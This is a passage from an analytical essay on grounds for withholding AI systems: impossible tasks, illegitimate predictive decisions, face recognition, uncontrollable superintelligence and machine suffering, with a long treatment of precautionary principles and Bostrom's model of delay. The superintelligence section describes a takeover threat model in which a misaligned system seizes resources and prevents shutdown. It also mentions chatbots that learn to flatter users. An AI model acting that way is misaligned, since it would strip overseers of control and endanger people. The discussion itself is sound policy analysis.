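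Refusal makes more sense for what Raji and colleagues call impossible tasks, an idea Sharma developed into the category of "Impossible AI". Some tasks are conceptually impossible because no plausible connection exists between the data and what the system predicts. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on inferring criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied in an open letter that a face could be related to criminality only through bias in the category of "criminality" itself. Other tasks are practically impossible because the necessary data do not exist. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in this group. A good forecast would need accurate records of where and when crimes occur, which police data cannot supply.

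Emotion recognition is harder to classify. Its opponents argue that it depends on Basic Emotion Theory, which holds that each inner emotion has a uniform outward expression, and Sharma cites research that rejects this link. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. In some, emotion-recognition systems showed limited agreement with the feelings that children reported, and systems trained on adults had difficulty recognising children's fear. A developer could retrain a system on children's faces and get closer agreement, so these results do not prove the task impossible. But if the theory is false, retraining cannot remove every error, because two people with the same expression may have different feelings.

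Many researchers and companies regard emotion recognition as unsolved rather than impossible. NIST has described some of this work as "emerging experimental". Like Sharma, Raji and colleagues concede that claims of impossibility are often contested, so critics may also need evidence of more ordinary failures.

A regulator can avoid much of this dispute by asking whether the seller's claims are true. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a misleading claim without showing that the seller meant to deceive anyone. But it has no jurisdiction over police departments, so it could stop a company from falsely advertising a crime-forecasting tool but not stop the police from using one.

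Evidence of validity, roughly that a tool measures what it claims to measure, would lift a refusal on this ground. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, turn this social science concept into questions for an agency deciding whether to build a predictive tool. A seller of emotion recognition might have to show that its results agree with a measure of emotion not based on faces, when tested on the people and in the setting the buyer has in mind. The setting matters because some failures appear only in realistic use, a problem that the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also raises about general-purpose models.

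A refusal on the ground that a task is impossible need only cover deployment, since it would take research to discover that the task was possible. Measuring criminality is an exception, because if there is no such trait, further research can't find a way to measure it.

### Accurate predictions and illegitimate decisions

An accurate prediction can still be a poor basis for a decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine predictive optimization, the practice behind pretrial risk scores, where the predictions come from machine learning. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, compiled 47 applications, and studied eight with especially large effects, including tools for hiring, lending, life insurance and child protection. They describe seven recurring flaws:

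- A correct prediction does not show which action will help, and the action can change the outcome. Setting a higher bail, for example, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.
- Developers predict what they can measure instead of what they care about. Optum's ImpactPro predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, but people with poor access to care can have great needs and low costs.
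- The people a tool scores may differ from those in its training data. Some places that use the Public Safety Assessment have a rate of violent reoffending less than a tenth of the rate in its data. A score that indicated a 10 percent risk in the original data might indicate 1 percent there.
- Many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. The healthcare company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Independent researchers measured 0.63.
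- A tool can perform differently for different groups, and equalising its error rates may leave an old inequality in place.
- People need a way to contest decisions, but hearing their objections takes back some of the time that automation saved. A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many had no recourse against decisions based on incorrect data.
- People may adapt to the score. One proposal would have allocated donated kidneys by how long each patient would probably live after a transplant. Since younger patients would tend to score better, a patient could have gained by letting her kidneys fail sooner.

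A child-protection tool can accurately predict the outcome it was built to predict and still mislead the agency using it. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate. The tool is meant to predict maltreatment, but it predicts whether a child will enter foster care or be referred several times within two years. These events depend on someone reporting the family or officials removing the child, so the tool could predict them perfectly without distinguishing maltreatment from official attention. Saha and colleagues report that child-protection systems can disadvantage poorer families because they count earlier use of public services as a sign of risk. Oregon withdrew a similar tool in 2022 after critics publicised racial bias in Allegheny's.

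Wang and colleagues conclude that any such application is illegitimate unless its developer can justify how it avoids the flaws, and they list questions that a community can put to the developer. This creates a presumption against the whole class, which a developer can rebut for a particular use. But a higher accuracy score would not be enough. New data could correct for a different population, and a better target might come closer to real need, but an agency would still have to decide whether to investigate a family or help it.

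Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in the abstract of the journal version that the flaws make predictive optimization "fail on its own terms". Part of this argument is that the tools do not work, since the sepsis predictor performed worse than its maker reported. The objection about legitimacy is distinct only where it would still apply if the predictions were accurate. The objections about choosing the wrong action and denying people an appeal meet that condition.

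A caseworker who decides whether to visit a family is also predicting what will happen to the child, and her guess may be less accurate than a score and harder to inspect. She too works from incomplete records and sees mostly families that somebody has reported. This is a good reason to compare any tool with the practice it would replace, but there are alternatives to a score besides unaided guessing. Researchers in the review by Saha and colleagues proposed better support for caseworkers, decisions by teams, and direct resources for families. These proposals change what the agency does for families rather than which families it picks, so a score's greater accuracy is not an argument against them.

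The presumption also covers very different uses. One of the eight applications, Navigate, predicts which students will drop out so that a university can offer them help. A student wrongly flagged by Navigate may be offered help she does not need, but a family wrongly flagged by a child-protection tool may be investigated. It is hard to see why both developers should carry the same burden. Because Wang and colleagues chose the eight for their impact, the cases also cannot show how common the flaws are among the other 39.

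### Harm that grows with performance

Some critics of face recognition would object to a perfect system at least as strongly as to a faulty one. *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (Stark, 2019) compares the technology to plutonium, which has very few uses outside weapons. Engineers use tiny amounts to power space probes, and governments otherwise control it strictly because its structure makes it toxic. Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, argues that face recognition is socially toxic in the same way, because the harm comes from what the software does, whatever its makers intend.

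Face recognition software assigns numbers to faces and compares them. Drawing on scholars of race such as Simone Browne, Stark argues that turning bodies into numbers has long helped people in power to present racial categories as natural facts, and that face recognition inevitably does the same. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found bias in the commercial face-analysis systems they tested, and Stark notes that many such systems had difficulty with darker-skinned women. But he argues that even a system that mapped every face with "technical perfection" would remain discriminatory, and would push even a society without racism towards racism.

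Stark's argument implies that the harm would remain even if facial recognition improved. Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who want a total ban and whose concerns Stark shares, give reasons to think that the harm would grow. People cannot easily hide or change their faces, existing databases, such as driving licence records, already link faces to names, and video surveillance is cheap and widespread. Because a poor system loses track of many people, improving its accuracy would allow it to follow more of them, and a perfect system could follow everybody.

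Hartzog and Selinger's argument is stronger because it depends only on the fact that a tool for finding people works on anyone. Stark's also depends on the premise that measuring faces must end in ranking people by race. A critic can reply that software can compare a traveller with her passport photograph without assigning her to a race. In some of Stark's examples, such as an app that sold filters labelled "Black" and "Asian", a company chose to use racial categories, and another company could choose not to.

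Others would regulate the technology instead, because they see legitimate uses for it in police work. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The “plutonium of AI”* (2019) gives the example of finding a missing child. But a camera network that searches a city for one child has to check the face of everyone who passes, so the benefit and the harm come from the same ability. A rule that limits searches to missing children would help for as long as the police obeyed it and no later government widened it. Comparing a photograph of a child the police have already found with a file of missing children is different, because it doesn't require watching the public.

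Stark accepts that a few uses of this narrower kind might be justified. He would ban face recognition "for almost all practical purposes", but suggests the US Food and Drug Administration might regulate devices that help visually impaired people. For identity checks, he borrows a rule from Sebastian Benthall, who advises against building a machine learning system for a class of decisions if a better method without machine learning already exists. A password or an identity card may often be enough.

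Better test scores would therefore not lift a refusal on this ground. Opponents of the refusal would need evidence that a particular use brings a benefit unavailable by other means and cannot grow into general identification. This ground is also a reason to stop early. Stark thinks the technology is toxic simply by being designed and built, while Hartzog and Selinger want a ban before the systems become entrenched. The plutonium analogy is less useful for enforcement, because plutonium is scarce, while anyone with the files can copy software.

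### Systems nobody can yet control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make one of the best-known cases against building superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- Developers grow AI models rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, and nobody can read from those numbers why the model behaves as it does.
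- Training rewards behaviour, so it does not settle what a model will pursue in new circumstances. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories.
- A system far more capable than people, with goals its developers did not intend, would take resources that people need and stop anyone from switching it off.
- Developers would not get a second attempt. They can learn from the failures of weak systems, but nobody would be left to learn from the first failure of a system strong enough to overpower humanity.

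The claims about what a superintelligence would do cannot be tested without building one, but the claim about training has some support from weaker models. Saha and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on people's preferences can learn to agree with users even when disagreement would be better. They also cite a study in which companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, responded inappropriately in nearly 80 percent of simulated adolescent crises. These failures show that developers do not reliably get the behaviour they want, but they do not show that a stronger system would seize power, and a developer can still correct or withdraw a chatbot.

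In 2022 Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control extremely premature. They argued that it assumes an industry that can make AI pursue any clearly stated objective and only has to choose the right one. General-purpose models have become much more capable since then, so the fear is harder to call premature. Yudkowsky and Soares also do not make that assumption, because they think developers cannot make a model pursue the objective they choose.

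A more general criticism comes from Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but object to three habits in arguments about superintelligence:

- treating its arrival as inevitable when it is one policy outcome among others;
- giving precise probabilities for events without precedent;
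- presenting a focus on extinction as neutral, when it draws attention and money away from present violations of rights.

The complaint about inevitability does not count against withholding. If superintelligence is a policy outcome that people can promote or avoid, a government can choose to avoid it, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. The complaint about probabilities is more damaging. Müller and Spielkamp object that a 1 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by endless future generations, outweighs everything else. The expected loss is large even without future generations, since 1 percent of the roughly eight billion people now alive is 80 million. But the 1 percent comes from experts' personal judgments, not from any observed frequency. Yudkowsky and Soares do not multiply a small probability by a vast number, because they think disaster is likely, but this stronger claim needs correspondingly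 better evidence.

Their remedy is a globally coordinated halt. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the book's website, explains that the decision cannot rest with developers because if one company stopped, another company or country would continue. It advises governments to consult experts on chips, data centres and the monitoring of foreign actors, and to give AI companies no veto. The halt has to come before training because the danger begins once a capable enough system exists, so keeping a finished model off the market would be too late.

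Better science could in principle end the halt. Researchers would need a method for making a system's goals safe, and good reason to believe the method would still work on a system more capable than the people testing it. The second requirement is the difficult one, because a long record of success with weaker systems would not satisfy it if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that those systems are a poor guide. A government that adopted their halt would therefore have to decide in advance what evidence it would accept without building the more capable system.

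### Systems that might suffer

The usual reason to withhold an AI system is to protect people, but in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for withholding some systems for their own sake. He called for a global moratorium until 2050 on synthetic phenomenology, the creation of conscious experience in machines. The moratorium would forbid researchers from directly aiming to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risking it.

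Metzinger proposed that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself as a subject, has states that feel bad to it, and cannot recognise those states as mere representations. If a developer created such a system by accident, anyone with the file could run thousands of copies, and the total suffering could grow quickly. The moratorium would give researchers time to find out which systems meet these four conditions. Metzinger expected to refine it as knowledge improved, and allowed that it might end before 2050 or continue afterwards.

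There is no accepted test for whether a machine meets the conditions. The closest is a 2023 study by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and a large group of colleagues, who compared existing AI systems with features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate but saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems with those features. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Some scientists and philosophers deny this, and if only living things can be conscious, Metzinger's moratorium would not protect anyone.

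The scope of the moratorium is also uncertain, because developers who do not know what produces consciousness cannot tell when they are risking it. The ban could be read to cover only a few laboratories that openly seek machine consciousness, leaving out every large commercial model, or it could stop much of AI research to prevent a harm that may be impossible. In 2025, Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed a less restrictive rule. An organisation could develop conscious AI only if the work would contribute significantly to understanding consciousness and preventing mistreatment, and if the organisation had effective ways to minimise suffering. This would let researchers study the problem directly, but they lack the ability to recognise suffering, which the rule depends on.

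Keeping a model off the market would not prevent it from suffering, because a system that can suffer could suffer in the laboratory. The refusal has to cover research that might create such a system.

### Matching the remedy to the ground

Saha and colleagues bring several of these grounds together in their review of AI safety for young people. They matched each risk with the measures researchers had suggested against it, which gave 80 pairs. The measure was only a proposal in half of the pairs and had been evaluated in 18 percent. The evaluations often measured technical performance, such as accuracy, rather than whether children were safer. Saha and colleagues conclude that restricted deployment, non-deployment and non-AI alternatives are legitimate safety measures when nobody can adequately control the risks, though they acknowledge that companies seldom choose these options.

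The reviewed studies suggest either keeping predictive tools in child welfare out of live use until they pass an independent audit, or helping caseworkers and families directly instead. Requiring an audit addresses the complaint that a tool does not work, but not the complaint that an agency should not choose families to investigate by predicting which ones other officials will report, since a tool could pass the audit and still be used that way. Saha and colleagues find the same problem in software that treats a quiet pupil as an engaged one, or autistic behaviour as something to correct. Measuring pupils more accurately would not fix such software, because the standard it applies is harmful.

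They also warn against relying on restriction alone. Some teenagers turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and they will still be lonely if the companion is taken away. Abrupt limits may send them to another product. The case for withholding companions from children is therefore stronger when someone also offers them human company.

A moratorium is appropriate when new knowledge could resolve the objection, for example that a tool has not been shown to work or that nobody can control it. If the objection is to the decision itself, or to what a working system would do, technical progress would not remove it, so a prohibition is appropriate. An opponent who demands a moratorium "until the technology improves" has accepted that improvement would be enough.

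| Ground | Stage to stop at | Duration | What would lift the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot do what its makers claim | Deployment | Until someone shows that it works; permanent if there is nothing to measure | Independent evidence of validity in the intended setting |
| Decisions based on its predictions are illegitimate | Deployment | No set end | A justification for the particular use, including a helpful action and a real appeal; accuracy alone is not enough |
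| It does more harm the better it works | Development, or deployment before the system becomes entrenched | No set end | Proof that a narrow use has a benefit unavailable by other means and cannot spread |
| Nobody can yet control it | Before training, worldwide | Until the science of control is adequate | A method of control that there is good reason to trust on systems more capable than their testers |
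| It might suffer | Research that aims at or knowingly risks consciousness | Until 2050, with earlier or later review | Good evidence about which systems can suffer, and a way to avoid building them |

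## The precautionary principle and who must prove what

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proven it. People who would refuse certain AI systems need such a rule because nobody can prove in advance that a more capable model will escape its developers' control, or that a future government will use a camera network against protesters. One motive for these rules was experience with earlier hazards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. People disregarded the danger because no one had proved scientifically that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time researchers established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

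### Rio and Wingspread

Governments adopted the best-known weak version at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle removes one excuse for inaction but does not oblige a government to act, so a government that finds every available measure too expensive can do nothing and still comply.

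The best-known strong version came from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists in 1998. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, makes four demands:

- When an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect.
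- The proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".
- The process must be "open, informed and democratic" and include the people whom the decision may affect.
- It must examine every alternative, "including no action".

The last demand makes refusal a permitted answer, which is the first of the four conditions for an open option. But the statement doesn't specify what the proponent has to prove. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) set the standard at "harmlessness", which no car or medicine could meet. Another strong version, quoted in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), covers only catastrophes. Under this version, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe.

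### The paralysis objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version of the principle, notably in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argued that precautions carry risks too, so the principle forbids every course of action, including the precaution itself. If it forbids a city to run a face recognition network because the network might harm protesters, it must also forbid a ban, because a kidnapper might go free. Sunstein thinks people overlook this contradiction because they focus on one threat at a time.

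In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Steel describes a dilemma that critics pose for the principle. They say that the strong version is incoherent and that the weak version is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking care. Triviality is the weaker objection, because the asbestos case suggests that people do demand near certainty when an industry is at stake. Steel also turns the weak version into a constraint on procedure. According to a review of the book, he wants decision-makers to avoid any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse.

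The charge of incoherence is harder to answer, and Steel rejects several attempts. One applies the principle only to threats supported by a minimum of evidence. This fails whenever the evidence that the precaution itself will cause harm meets the same minimum. Another considers only the danger at hand, as when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics against infection and sets aside the evolution of resistant bacteria. Steel replies that nothing justifies ignoring a plausible and significant harm. Some philosophers argue that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. But a regulation is itself an act of government, so this argument would count against a regulation that causes harm.

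### Gardiner's and Steel's answers

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers the objection by limiting when the principle applies. He starts from maximin, a rule for choosing the option with the best worst case. Applied everywhere, maximin is absurdly timid. It prefers an option that yields either 7 or 6 to one that yields either 15 or 5, even if the 5 is very unlikely. Gardiner (2006) therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions:

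1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The precaution must also guarantee an acceptable minimum outcome. A precaution that might itself end in disaster fails this condition, so the rule does not lead to paralysis. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance.

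Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy. Almost any rule supports a precaution that sacrifices little and surely averts a catastrophe, so Gardiner's case gives no guidance about harder ones. In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Sven Ove Hansson, two rules lead to opposite choices. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it, whether it would recover anyway, or whether it will die regardless. The lake's death counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to land animals as −5. Under maximin, we should do nothing, because the worst case is then −12 instead of −17. Under minimax regret, which minimises the largest amount by which a choice could fall short of the best one available, we should add the chemical, because the largest shortfall is then 5 instead of 7. Both rules have defenders who call them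 precautionary. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further than Steel, arguing that Gardiner's rule does not match people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases.

Gardiner's first condition also makes precaution depend on not knowing the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better foundation for the principle than aversion to unknown probabilities. If so, a reliable estimate that a system had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would not by itself end the case for caution.

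Steel's own formulation of the principle has three parts that users fill in: how much must be known, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution follows. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate, meaning that it passes tests of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the same version of the principle, with the same thresholds, must not also recommend against the precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test. A version that applies to catastrophes can therefore support banning a chemical if the ban would only raise prices, because higher prices are not a catastrophe. This answers Sunstein's objection wherever the threat is much worse than the side effects of the remedy. However, the thresholds are open to manipulation, since advocates can set the required level of harm just above what their own remedy might cause.

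### A camera network and a training run

Suppose a city wants to run live face recognition on all its street cameras. Under the Rio version, officials could not put off safeguards just because no study had proved that the cameras deter protest. But the network works by tracking everyone in view, so the main dispute is over values rather than uncertain facts, and Rio does little to settle it. Under Wingspread, the police would have to make their case in a process that included residents and considered having no network. Gardiner's rule probably does not apply, because testers can measure some of the risks, such as false matches, and many people care a great deal about benefits such as finding a kidnapped child.

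Whether Steel's version allows a ban depends on which harm triggers the principle. A ban fails the consistency test if the trigger is serious harm to some residents, since an unsolved violent crime is also a serious harm. It passes if the trigger is the loss of anonymity for a whole city, but the city would then have to ask whether a less restrictive measure, such as allowing searches only of still images from a crime scene, would protect anonymity just as well.

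Suppose a developer plans a training run that it expects to yield a system more capable than any before. Rio would again only stop the government from citing the lack of proof that developers will lose control as a reason for inaction. The government could still choose between tests, monitoring and a halt. Wingspread is much stricter here than it was for the cameras, because a city can run a small trial of a camera network but nobody can test a model before it exists. The developer would have to use evidence from weaker models to argue that the run is safe, though Yudkowsky and Soares consider such models a poor guide. If that argument fell short, the run would not go ahead.

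Gardiner's conditions fit the training run better than they fit the cameras. The probabilities are unreliable and extinction is unacceptable. People who dismiss the danger as science fiction would deny that it is realistic, but a threat can be plausible, meaning that scientific arguments support it, even if it is very improbable. It is less clear that the condition of caring little about the potential gains is met. A healthy person with a good life may care little about what superintelligence would add, but someone with a fatal illness that it might cure will care a great deal.

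Under Steel's version, the answer depends on how far the halt extends. If one country stopped and a less careful developer elsewhere carried on, the halt could lead to the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, so it would fail the consistency test. A halt that covered every country and let inspectors check compliance would have a better chance of passing. For the training run, a strict reading of Wingspread leads to refusal, while Rio permits almost any response. The other two versions depend on how much people value the gains and what rivals would do, neither of which Wingspread mentions.

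### What changes when the burden moves

CalEPA (2003), a document from California's environmental agency, describes the usual arrangement, in which the public has to prove that an activity is dangerous and those who carry it out are treated as innocent until proven guilty. Residents who oppose a police camera network then have to find a researcher, money and access to the department's data. If the burden of proof moves to the proponent, the department or its vendor has to produce and pay for the study. This is fairer to residents, but it gives the vendor control over research in which it has a financial interest, and it favors large companies, which can afford studies that small ones cannot.

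The burden of proof also has to apply to the right claim. A vendor could meet Virginia's accuracy standard without showing how often its software identified the wrong person, or that using it benefited anyone.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. The system can then be released if opponents have to prove it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it is safe. Laws that require approval before release, such as those for medicines, are a familiar way of putting the burden on the developer.

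Unreliable tests widen the gap between "no evidence of danger" and "evidence of safety". Suppose three in ten systems of some class are dangerous, and an evaluation flags 60 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. A system that passes still has a 16 percent chance of being dangerous. The developer can truthfully say the evaluation found no evidence of danger. A regulator who needed proof of danger would approve the system, but one who wanted the chance of danger below 1 percent would refuse it. If the evaluation flagged 99 percent of dangerous systems, a pass would cut the chance to about 0.5 percent, and both regulators would approve.

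Five passes in a row on the weaker evaluation would also bring the chance below 1 percent, but only if each evaluation made its mistakes independently. If all five missed the same problems, the last four would add almost no evidence. The stricter regulator also makes mistakes, since 84 percent of the systems she holds back after a single pass are safe. How much evidence is enough therefore depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Steel describes this as a value judgment that scientific findings do not settle.

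For superintelligence, evidence of danger is unusually hard to produce. The physicist Michael Nielsen describes three obstacles, which he calls persuasion paradoxes. As Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains them:

- A route to disaster that people can describe in detail does not need superhuman intelligence to discover.
- A strong enough argument that disaster is coming would probably lead people to prevent it.
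- The most direct proof would be a concrete plan for extinction, which sensible people hesitate to write or share.

When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could specify which materials would be fissionable and why. If the public must prove to that standard that superintelligence is dangerous, it will probably fail whether or not the danger is real. Nielsen accepts that it is reasonable to ask for a detailed argument. His paradoxes show that lacking such an argument is weak evidence of safety. But they are not evidence of danger, and someone could use them to defend almost any fear about a system cleverer than people.

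### Lost benefits and dynamism

The usual case against precaution in AI is that people would lose the benefits. Daniel Castro, the critic of San Francisco's ban, and Michael McLaughlin argued in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the principle would limit innovation and discourage people from adopting AI, which would harm economic growth and social progress. This is a good reason not to apply a strong version of the principle to AI as a whole, most of which threatens nobody's life or liberty. It has less force against withholding a particular class of systems that people have singled out because of a specific danger. The fact that most new technologies do more good than harm is weak evidence about such a class. Under Steel's consistency test, lost benefits also count when losing them would be a serious harm.

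Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, raises a different objection, about who gets to decide. *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) borrows the distinction between dynamism and stasis from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Dynamism is "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", while stasis values stability and control. Postrel complains that stasis makes people with new ideas justify them to boards and commissions, as a reversed burden of proof does. Toner counts the 2023 campaign to require licences for training the most capable models as an example of stasis. That August she co-organised two workshops on how such licensing could work, which concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time.

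Toner's alternatives include transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits and openly available models, though with some "precautionary friction" before a developer releases the most capable models openly. All but the last leave the decision to build with the developer. She concedes, however, that AI also threatens a dynamic future. People could use it to seize power, AI systems could take over, or humans could gradually give up control. A world in which people are dead or powerless would not count as dynamic, even if its machines were inventive. She offers no solution that preserves dynamism and removes these dangers.

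Toner's argument is therefore stronger against some forms of withholding than others. A permanent licensing board with wide discretion would concentrate power over who may experiment. A ban on one narrow class of systems leaves people free to try anything else, and a ban on live face recognition could even protect dynamism by denying the police a tool of central control.

### Bostrom's model of delay

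The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work introduced many readers to the idea of superintelligence, has calculated what delay might cost. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure disease and ageing. In his view, developing it resembles risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The simplest model of Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If a successful launch kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. With *x* as the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy if

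(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. When Bostrom discounts later years by 3 percent a year and assumes no progress in safety, the best choice in his model at a risk of 50 percent is never to launch.

His next model allows for waiting while research makes AI safer. Each year of delay costs lives that a successful launch would have saved, but lowers the risk of the launch. Let *m* be the yearly death rate now, *n* the rate after success, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Without discounting, his formula amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

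(*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *r*).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching once the risk falls to about 19 percent. That means waiting 8.1 months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. A later version adds discounting, a better life after success, and aversion to risk. With the same rate of safety progress and a starting risk of 50 percent or more, the recommended launch still carries roughly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

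The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. The world's actual death rate is 0.8 percent a year (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people alive are not yet old. Using 0.8 percent in the formula lowers the risk at which to stop waiting from 19 percent to about 6 percent and lengthens the wait from 8.1 months to several years.

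In a more detailed model, the best length for a pause depends less on the death rate. Safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for a year, and slowly after that. If such a system existed today with a risk of 20 percent, the best pause would be 1.3 years, even if people's death rate had already dropped to the level that success would bring. For a risk of 80 percent, the same drop would lengthen the best pause from 6.3 years to 18. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build the capability quickly, then pause before full deployment.

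Bostrom's argument for moving quickly depends on a model that counts the risk of catastrophe only at launch. The model assumes that developers can train a system, hold it and study it for a year without losing control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that assumption. If the danger begins as soon as a capable enough system exists, pausing before launch is too late, and the burst of safety research expected during the pause may never happen. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that developers can reliably contain.

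The calculation also leaves out future generations, which Bostrom deferred to later work. He adopts a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another objected that a count of healthy years omits other things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. He added that concern for children is a reason to delay, but that concern for elderly parents favours haste.

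Bostrom's paper says that it does not by itself support any particular policy, but readers may take it as a call to hurry. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarized it under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The surgery analogy encourages that reading, but a patient consents to her own operation, whereas a launch would expose billions of people to risks they had not agreed to. The Wingspread statement addresses this by demanding a democratic process that includes affected parties. Bostrom answers that the analysis can inform the choice, whoever ought to make it.

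Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire:

- It could come too early and discredit later calls to stop.
- Research could move to military programmes or less cooperative countries.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that progress leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- Enforcement could require a control apparatus that makes society more totalitarian.
- A temporary halt could harden into a permanent one.

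Under Steel's test of consistency, a government would weigh these harms, which differ with the kind of pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts any present lead at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his model.

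## When waiting is worth more than deciding now

In Bostrom's model, a pause has value because safety research makes the eventual launch less dangerous. Waiting can have value even if nobody improves the system, because a government that learns before release that a system is harmful can still refuse it, but may be unable to withdraw it afterwards. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value keeping such an option open in decisions about land.

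### Arrow and Fisher's result

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased towards developing wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version of the model. An authority decides whether to preserve or develop a tract of land, first now and then in a later period. Land developed now stays developed. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state, but everyone will know by the second decision.

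Analysts usually replace the uncertain future benefits with their average and pick the option with the higher total. Fisher admits that he did this himself. Let *P* be the later benefit of preserved land and *D* the later benefit of developed land, both uncertain now, and let E stand for the average over what might turn out to be true. An authority that preserves the land now and ignores learning values the later period at

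max(E[*P*], E[*D*]).

An authority that expects to learn the facts before it chooses values the same period at

E[max(*P*, *D*)].

Waiting is worth at least as much when the analysis accounts for what will be learned in the meantime as when it doesn't, because choosing after seeing the facts is at least as good as choosing before. The difference is the quasi-option value of delaying an irreversible choice. Developing now has no such value, since information that arrives afterwards can't undo the decision. An analyst who leaves learning out therefore undervalues waiting but not development, which biases the comparison toward developing now. Claude Henry published the same result in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect.

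According to an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, waiting can be worth more than deciding now only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. If a city can cancel a camera contract cheaply and delete the data, it loses little by trying the cameras, so the argument for waiting is weak. The argument is much stronger when a developer plans to publish a model's files, because nobody can recall the copies.

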